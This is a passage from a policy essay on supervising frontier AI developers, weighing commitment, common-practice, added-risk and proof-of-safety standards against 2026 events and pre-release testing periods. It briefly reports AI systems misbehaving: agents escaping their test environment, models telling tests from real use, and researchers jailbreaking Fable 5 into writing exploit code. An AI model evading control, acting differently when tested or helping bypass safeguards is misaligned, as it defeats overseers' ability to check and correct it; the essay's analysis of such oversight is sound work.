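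Even so, part of the state's case is about broken promises. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet, but they suggest that the commitments standard would be much easier to apply with a supervisor's access. In February 2026 a supervisor could have asked for the drafts of the disputed clause and the records of the internal safety group that approved the launch, and found out whether anyone at OpenAI had interpreted the clause the company's way before the Midas Project complained.

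### How a supervisor might read an unclear promise

No authority has ruled on GPT-5.3-Codex, so this analysis only applies the commitments standard to the public facts. As a tie-breaker, courts read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. That seems fair here, because OpenAI wrote the framework alone and could have amended it at any time before the launch. OpenAI could reply that a state should not punish a company for breaking a rule that can honestly be read two ways.

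That is a good argument against a fine, but a weaker one against a matter requiring attention (MRA), which only calls for a correction. An examiner who used the tie-breaker would find a breach of SB 53, and it would be substantive enough for an MRA because the missing safeguards concerned a model that OpenAI itself had rated High for cybersecurity. An examiner who accepted OpenAI's reading would find no breach and could only make an observation that the clause needed rewriting.

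OpenAI could satisfy even the MRA without changing the model, by rewriting the clause so that the safeguards clearly did not apply.

### When a developer rewrites its promise

Both state laws let developers change their frameworks. In New York, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and California has a similar rule. Neither law requires the developer to convince anyone that the change is justified.

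Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

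The company's main reason was that a lone pause might make the world less safe. If one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would fall behind in safety research that requires the newest models. Anthropic also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, notably protection against theft by hostile states. It added that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

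These are serious reasons, and a supervisor might accept some of them, but a company under commercial pressure would also find them attractive. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company most, which is likely when rivals are close behind. There were also earlier signs of the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, had already pointed to a clause in the earlier policy under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause.

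Under the commitments standard, Anthropic's change leads to no finding, because the company published and explained it, and a company can't break a commitment it no longer has. Critics consider this close to a refutation of the standard. The standard also gives companies a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework, as it stood before the change, scored highest at 34 percent, and the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8 percent. An examiner who looked only for broken promises would have far more to check at Anthropic than at Cohere.

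The wording of frameworks often makes a breach hard to prove. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedged important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". An examiner could hardly ever show that xAI had broken that promise. The researchers conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Their scores measure what companies wrote, but a company may do more or less in practice than it promised.

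Some changes to a developer's safety framework are plainly improvements. In August 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of its framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). A rule against changing frameworks would have blocked that revision too.

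A supervisor could partly address the problem by looking at timing. If a company loosens a threshold a month before a model would have crossed it, the examiner can ask who proposed the change, what the safety staff thought of it and whether the launch date came up, much as the Dutch central bank asks how a board reached its decision. The examiner could also apply the old text to any model already in training when the company changed it. No law requires this, but it would preserve fair notice and companies would gain less from last-minute changes. Neither measure helps with a company that never promised much.

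### The case for common practice

The common-practice standard covers even a developer that has promised almost nothing, because the examiner can ask why it omits a precaution that most of its competitors take. Supporters also think the standard is fair to developers, since it requires only what some competent company has already managed and draws on the judgement of many engineers instead of one official. The prudence condition in bank law, at least as worded, works the same way.

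The state laws support the same conclusion. One of the ten subjects in New York's law is how a developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices" into its framework. The developer only has to describe how it does this, so the clause does not make the consensus binding. But a supervisor could reasonably ask what the developer thinks the consensus is.

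The weakness of judging developers by common practice is that they may all be doing something foolish, or the experts may disagree. Courts have long dealt with both problems.

In March 1928 two American tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, towed coal barges up the Atlantic coast into a gale, and two of the barges were lost. Other tugs had received radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply them, so the owner could say it had followed the custom of the trade. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and noted that a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable.

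English law is more lenient toward a defendant when the experts disagree. John Bolam suffered serious fractures in 1954 when a hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors always used relaxants, and others thought them an unnecessary danger. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

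Taken literally, *Bolam* would let any profession clear its members by sending a few respectable witnesses. The House of Lords limited the rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. The doctor argued that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether leaving it out would have been proper. The Lords held that expert opinion protects a defendant only if it has a logical basis, meaning the experts weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. They expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and here they accepted the opinion that favoured the hospital.

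An AI supervisor could use all three cases. Where competent experts disagree, *Bolam* protects a developer that follows either camp, and *Bolitho* lets the examiner ask for that camp's reasoning. A developer that answered only that its rivals do the same would fail that test, because the answer contains no view about risk. Where every developer neglects a precaution, *Hooper* supports a finding of imprudence if the precaution is available, effective and cheap. The banking agencies reserved the power to make the same finding about widespread practices.

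The analogy with medicine is weakest on who counts as a responsible body of opinion. A hospital's lawyers can call doctors from hundreds of other hospitals, but there are perhaps ten frontier AI companies, and many of the people who best understand the models work for one of them or own its shares. A supervisor would want to hear from experts outside the companies before accepting that opinion was divided. *Bolam* also offers little help to a developer that keeps quiet about a model's risks, because the UK Supreme Court decided in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that medical opinion does not settle which risks a doctor has to disclose to a patient.

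### What AI experts agree on

The evidence that AI experts agree is better than one might expect, but quite general. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about what leading developers should do to 92 experts from the companies, universities and civil society. Fifty-one replied. On average they agreed with every statement, including one that a developer should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Ninety-eight percent agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use the model and have testers attack it to find flaws.

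That survey is now old for this field, and the researchers chose whom to ask. In a later survey, published in November 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 specialists in areas that included AI safety, critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction to judge 27 measures. The best-rated measures were reporting of safety incidents, outside audits before release and risk assessment before release. More than 60 percent of the experts rated each of them effective across the survey's four kinds of risk.

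A developer that did no risk assessment before a release would therefore have little expert support, and an examiner could call the omission imprudent with some confidence. Few real disputes are so simple. Nearly everyone supports testing before release, for example, but an examiner cannot learn from the surveys whether five days of testing is enough. To answer that kind of question, the supervisor would have to consult experts again or look at what the companies do.

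### How far safety frameworks converge

METR compared the elements of the twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the framework, and eleven describe security for model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Eight include conditions for halting development, although Anthropic has loosened its condition since the version METR used. Only seven describe trying to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

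The policies agree less about which risks to cover. METR lists eleven of the twelve as covering biological or chemical weapons in some form, but only six as covering the automation of AI research. The thresholds for weapons also differ. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model could easily cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Meta's, for instance if several older models already gave the same help.

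Stelling and colleagues measured the gap between companies in another way. The median framework scored 18 percent, but a company at the median could triple its score to 54 percent by copying the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best combination scored 75 percent. These percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights, and on some subjective scoring. The best provisions still give a supervisor a useful list of commitments that at least one competitor has found practicable to make.

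Under the bank rule, an examiner could not fault a developer merely for falling short of that 54 percent. The omissions that all twelve companies share are more interesting. For example, none of them promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression. Such a promise would burden developers little, so the reasoning in the *Hooper* case might apply. A developer could reply that it must first remove trade secrets and instructions for misuse from such reports. That would justify limited redaction, but hardly suppressing the conclusions. An examiner applying the standard this way would probably issue an observation. To go further, the examiner would have to show how suppressing a report could reasonably be expected to lead to a catastrophe.

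Common practice can also decline. Several companies measure acceptable risk partly by what their competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. If one developer dropped a precaution because a rival had dropped it, and a third then cited them both, an examiner who looked only at common practice would find all three in line with their peers. *Bolitho* offers some protection, because it lets the examiner insist on an argument about the risk itself. A written code also offers some, because it does not change each time a company lowers its standards.

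### The European Code of Practice

The most developed code is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting under the European Commission's AI Office. The developers were among about a thousand companies, researchers, civil society groups and other participants who could comment on the Code, but they did not control its text.

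The Code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk under EU law, and it is more specific than the American statutes. California lets developers define their own capability thresholds. Under the Code, risk tiers should be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to a passage METR quotes. The Code also has a 20-day guideline for testing.

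Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Commission and the member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way for companies that sign and follow it to show compliance. Companies that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission in another way. In the United States the Code has no legal force, but a supervisor there could treat it as evidence of accepted practice, as a court might treat a professional body's guidelines.

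That evidence is fairly strong, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed. Some no doubt signed because it was the easiest way to deal with the Commission, not because they thought every measure prudent. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A rival source of common practice may be emerging in the United States. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies there have begun work on adopting a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump.

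Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. A supervisor applying *Bolam* could not dismiss Meta as an irresponsible outlier, since it is one of the few companies with the expertise to judge. But Meta's stated objection was to the Code's legal effects, and a precaution can be prudent even if it goes beyond what a statute requires. Under *Bolitho*, the examiner could ask, for each measure Meta leaves out, why the model is safe enough without it.

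## Judging developers by evidence of added risk or by proof of safety

A supervisor who asks why a model is safe enough has to assess the risk itself, rather than compare the developer with its promises or its peers, and can use either of two standards. Under the added-risk standard, the supervisor objects only if evidence shows that a practice adds material risk to what already exists. Under the proof-of-safety standard, the supervisor objects unless the developer has shown that the risk is acceptably low. The two standards usually lead to the same ruling when the evidence is good. But evidence about frontier models is often poor, and then a supervisor using the added-risk standard lets the developer go ahead, while one requiring proof of safety objects.

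### The world with the practice and without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the added-risk method in six steps. The paper is about models with published weights, but a supervisor could apply the same steps to any disputed practice. It defines "marginal risk" as the extra risk a model poses to society compared with a reference point, such as older technology or closed models. An earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, also recommended this comparison.

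1. Name the threat: who would cause the harm, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk beyond what those defences can handle.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

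A supervisor would also need to weigh the downsides of intervening. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method alone is not enough to decide on a release, because it does not account for the benefits of a release or what people lose if it never happens.

They tried the method on two threats and got different answers. They judged the added risk of open models low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and the researchers knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model. They judged the added risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person and many such models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop.

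The answer about security flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. An examiner would have to repeat the analysis for each generation of models.

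### Why speculation is not enough

The best argument for the added-risk standard is that speculative harm can justify any restriction. Almost any general-purpose tool could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, and no developer can prove that it won't. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can a web search. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The models in those studies are long out of date, but asking for the comparison is still sensible.

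Intervention also has downsides for people outside the company. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argue that arbitrary government controls will make companies slow down new models and deprive the public of powerful tools, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. A supervisor who needs evidence before objecting is less likely to cause that harm without any benefit.

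But the evidence often does not exist. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available. It adds that even a good comparison on release day does not settle how much harm the model could do once users have modified it.

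The baseline for judging added risk also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards, and uses Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, as an example. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same behaviour would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

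That makes sense for one jailbreak, but it is less reassuring for a series of releases. Suppose each new model raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 10 percent over its predecessor, and the supervisor ignores any increase below 20 percent. Every release passes, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). A supervisor could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does when it compares the help its models give with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. But then a developer might be held responsible for a capability that anyone can already get elsewhere.

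Another limit, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method covers only threats that someone has already identified.

### What a safety case contains

Under the proof-of-safety standard, the developer has to argue that its system is safe, usually in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

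A safety case has four parts, and Buhl and colleagues sketch each for an imaginary chatbot. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who may use it, here anyone with a free online account. The objective states how much risk is acceptable. In the sketch, the model's yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, because it lacks certain dangerous abilities. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release. If the model improves by more than forecast, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

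A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes three other arguments: that control measures would stop the model from causing one, that the model would behave well even though it could cause one, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

To meet this standard, a developer has to show that it kept its promises and explain why keeping them makes the risk acceptable. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether a clause in the company's framework required certain safeguards. Whatever the clause meant, a reviewer of a safety case would have asked whether the model was safe enough without them.

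Other industries have used safety cases for decades. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and some railways have to approve one before they license a facility or an operator. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics of design rules said the rules did not make companies think about the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics of safety cases say the method can create a false sense of assurance, since a good safety case is hard to write and review.

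### Who wants proof, and who wants licences

Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases now, and want governments to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. A regulator could at first collect safety cases without the power to block a model, and seek that power only if evidence of serious risk appeared.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a compatible approach, in which regulators start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe, and closely oversee how companies meet them. The paper assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety measures and that regulators can judge a measure more easily than they can specify one.

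Licensing goes further, because a company needs permission before it acts. Wills's scheme for supervising AI developers includes such a licence. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March 2026 that would make federal safety evaluations of advanced AI mandatory, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a supervisor with the authority to stop a system. They point out that independent evaluators can currently examine systems and issue warnings but cannot stop them.

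### The cases nobody can write yet

Opponents reply that no one yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for the most capable models. Buhl and colleagues largely agree, saying that researchers do not know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

A developer relying on its record alone would need about 30 million model-years without such an event to be 95 percent confident of meeting the target in their sketch, a yearly risk below one in ten million. (When no event has occurred, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the period of observation.) The developer therefore has to base its case on what the model can do and how its safeguards work.

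The simplest such argument, that the model isn't capable enough, fails as models improve. It would already be hard to make about Mythos 5 and hacking. The developer then has to rely on safeguards, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Testing has also become less informative because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping that incident is no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

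Taken literally, then, the proof-of-safety standard could block the most capable models. Its supporters could answer that a company should not sell a product unless it can show that the risk is tolerable. They could also support a weaker standard, since the acceptable level of risk is a political choice and a supervisor could require a safety case only for the few models whose capabilities are clearly dangerous. But someone still has to decide what to do when the safety case for such a model is plausible but incomplete, as the first ones almost certainly will be.

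### One inconclusive test, two rulings

An invented example shows how the two standards differ. A developer tests whether its new model helps novices plan laboratory work that experts consider a stand-in for one step towards a biological weapon. It gives 100 novices the model and another 100 the best existing tools. Twelve succeed with the model and eight with the existing tools. The supervisor has decided that an increase in the success rate of 10 percentage points or more would be material.

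The measured increase is 4 points, but with so few people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +12. The model may provide no help, or more than the supervisor can accept. The table compares this result with two clearer ones, which are also invented.

| Successes with the model and without it | Increase in points (95 percent interval) | Added-risk examiner | Proof-of-safety examiner |
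|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 and 8 of 100 | 4 (−4 to 12) | Does not object | Objects |
| 120 of 1,000 and 80 of 1,000 | 4 (1 to 7) | Does not object | Does not object |
| 220 of 1,000 and 80 of 1,000 | 14 (11 to 17) | Objects | Objects |

The examiners disagree only about the first result. One sees no evidence of a material increase, while the other thinks the result does not rule one out. Both have read the test correctly and differ over who should bear the burden when evidence is missing, so another expert opinion on the statistics would not help them.

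Both approaches make mistakes. If the true increase were 10 points, a test with 100 people in each group would miss it more than 40% of the time, and the added-risk examiner would then let the model through. If the model were no help, the same test would fail to rule out a material increase about 25% of the time, and the proof-of-safety examiner would then hold back a harmless model. Which mistake is worse depends on how bad the harm would be, how much people would lose from a delay, and whether the developer could reverse its decision, which it cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

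The standards also give developers different incentives to test. A developer judged by evidence of added risk benefits from small, weak tests, because they rarely find anything. A developer that must prove safety has to run a test large enough to be informative. A supervisor with access to the company can reduce the first problem by requiring a larger test, such as one with 1,000 people in each group, instead of accepting that the developer doesn't know whether the risk is higher.

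On the ruling scale adapted from bank law, the added-risk examiner would make no finding on the 100-person test, or at most an observation that it was too small. The proof-of-safety examiner would call the release imprudent but could not issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), because an inconclusive test does not show that a catastrophe could reasonably be expected. A legislature that wanted full proof of safety would have to place the burden of proof on the developer for harm as well as prudence. The examiner could then issue an MRA and tell the company to run the larger test before release.

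### The executive order of June 2026

In 2026 the US federal government moved back and forth between these positions without formally adopting either. In April Anthropic announced that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful to release to the general public. The lawyer Katherine Forrest calls the announcement a wake-up call for many in government. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June.

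*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, written by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for clients of the law firm Skadden, describes the voluntary review that the order created. Agencies were to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The next users would be "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with the government.

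The order also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so developers do not formally have to prove anything before release. Levi and colleagues still expect some pressure to take part, since companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

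Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

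The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the order was most likely based on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often done this for exports of computer chips to China, but never on this scale. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes the move as unprecedented, because it applied export law to the mere use of a model.

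Anthropic answered with an added-risk argument. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replies that other public models could do the same, and that applying the directive's standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company later reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the exploit code.

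If those results are right, an examiner who required evidence of added risk would have had no reason to object to Fable 5, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, so a supervisor would want to repeat them, which would not take long.

An examiner who required proof of safety would have been harder to satisfy. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 depended on the safeguards, because the underlying model was dangerous without them. A successful bypass weakens that case even if the first request that gets through is harmless. Anthropic had set its filters to block many probably innocent requests as a safety margin, and it said that the bypass had let through only requests within that margin. That argument is reasonable, and it belongs in a safety case, where a reviewer could test it before the launch.

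The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refused more innocent requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to major new models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In effect, Anthropic had borne the burden of satisfying officials. But officials had never stated what level of risk they would accept, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell how much evidence would be enough next time.

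### Did the government clear GPT-5.6?

OpenAI's next model went through a gentler version of the same process. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers the government had approved. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI supplied customers' names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI said it had agreed to the government's request voluntarily but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

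In July, after further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI announced a general launch. Axios' *Scoop* cited a source who said that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies.

The official was right that the executive order gives the government no power to approve a model. But OpenAI received the request for a staged release within weeks of the Commerce Department shutting down a rival's models, and it would have been unwise to treat the request as optional. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the arrangement "informal" licensing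 without consistent rules.

Whether the government "cleared" GPT-5.6 matters because clearance would make officials answerable for their judgement. A licensing agency normally publishes its criteria and lets a company appeal. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no decision to appeal, and the public could not learn whether officials had been persuaded, or by what evidence.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

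In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. By October it was circulating a draft of such a statute in Congress, and Politico published the text. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on the scale of the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

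*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and that the draft bars every other agency from suspending a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

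The draft would have answered most of Anthropic's complaints about June, because officials would have had to give reasons and convince a judge. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies". But the government would have to prove more under the draft than under the added-risk standard. In the invented example, both examiners would object to a model that raised novices' success rate by 14 points. A court might still refuse to block that model, because the test would show that it helps novices, not that anyone is about to attack. A steady 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster would probably not count as imminent either.

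Much would then depend on who collects the evidence. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk, but they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, which would set standards for evaluators and make it easier to block a model. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

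After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough". It also suggested that later proposals would address some other objections. The leaked text gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could move the burden of proof back towards developers.

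## Short testing periods before release

How much a developer knows about a new model depends partly on how long people have tested it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People involved complained that the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

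Testers had other complaints. OpenAI had committed to training its models further on purpose-built data to test whether they could be misused, for example to help with biological weapons. The newspaper found that the company had run these tests only on older, less capable models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, so the public could receive a version that nobody had fully tested. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

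OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No law at the time specified how long it had to test.

### How long outside testers get

METR had about three weeks with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, so the newspaper's account cannot be true of every tester. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods disclosed in system cards and testers' reports. miclchen used an AI model for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the originals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gives a matching range for GPT-5 of more than two weeks and at most three.

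The table shows the main entries, plus a last row from METR (2026). Companies and testers count in calendar days, weeks or business days, so the final column gives every period in weekdays.

| Model | Outside tester | Documented period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | 5 |
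| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | "15 days" (OpenAI) or "three weeks" (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
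| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

Two standards recommend longer testing periods. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, calls the same period "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. Both allow exceptions, and AEF-1 allows considerable flexibility for minor updates.

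All the testing periods in the table are shorter than 20 business days, and the median is six. GPT-5's was the closest to 20. METR received its first checkpoint of the model 20 weekdays before the launch, but its work took three weeks, and it is unclear whether it still had access after that.

The table probably makes the industry look more uniform than it is, because many developers never say how long outsiders had to test their models. In their own answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google said one outside tester had Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than three weeks and at most five, and xAI said testers it didn't name had Grok-4 for more than five weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that by July 2026 some testers said they sometimes got days where they had once had weeks.

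All of these figures are for testing by outsiders. A developer's own staff can start testing as soon as there is something to test, and five days of outside testing after months of internal testing is very different from five days in total. An examiner would have to separate internal from outside testing, which the press accounts of April 2025 do not clearly do.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint. That period included eight weekdays before the release, counting that Monday, and Apollo has indicated that it had even less time for testing. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments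 it needed would take a significant amount of time.

Anthropic's system card disclosed the short testing periods. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the model for a week, and the UK AI Security Institute had it for three working days. Apollo Research declined to give an opinion on whether the model was safe, and Anthropic launched it without one.

### What extra time buys

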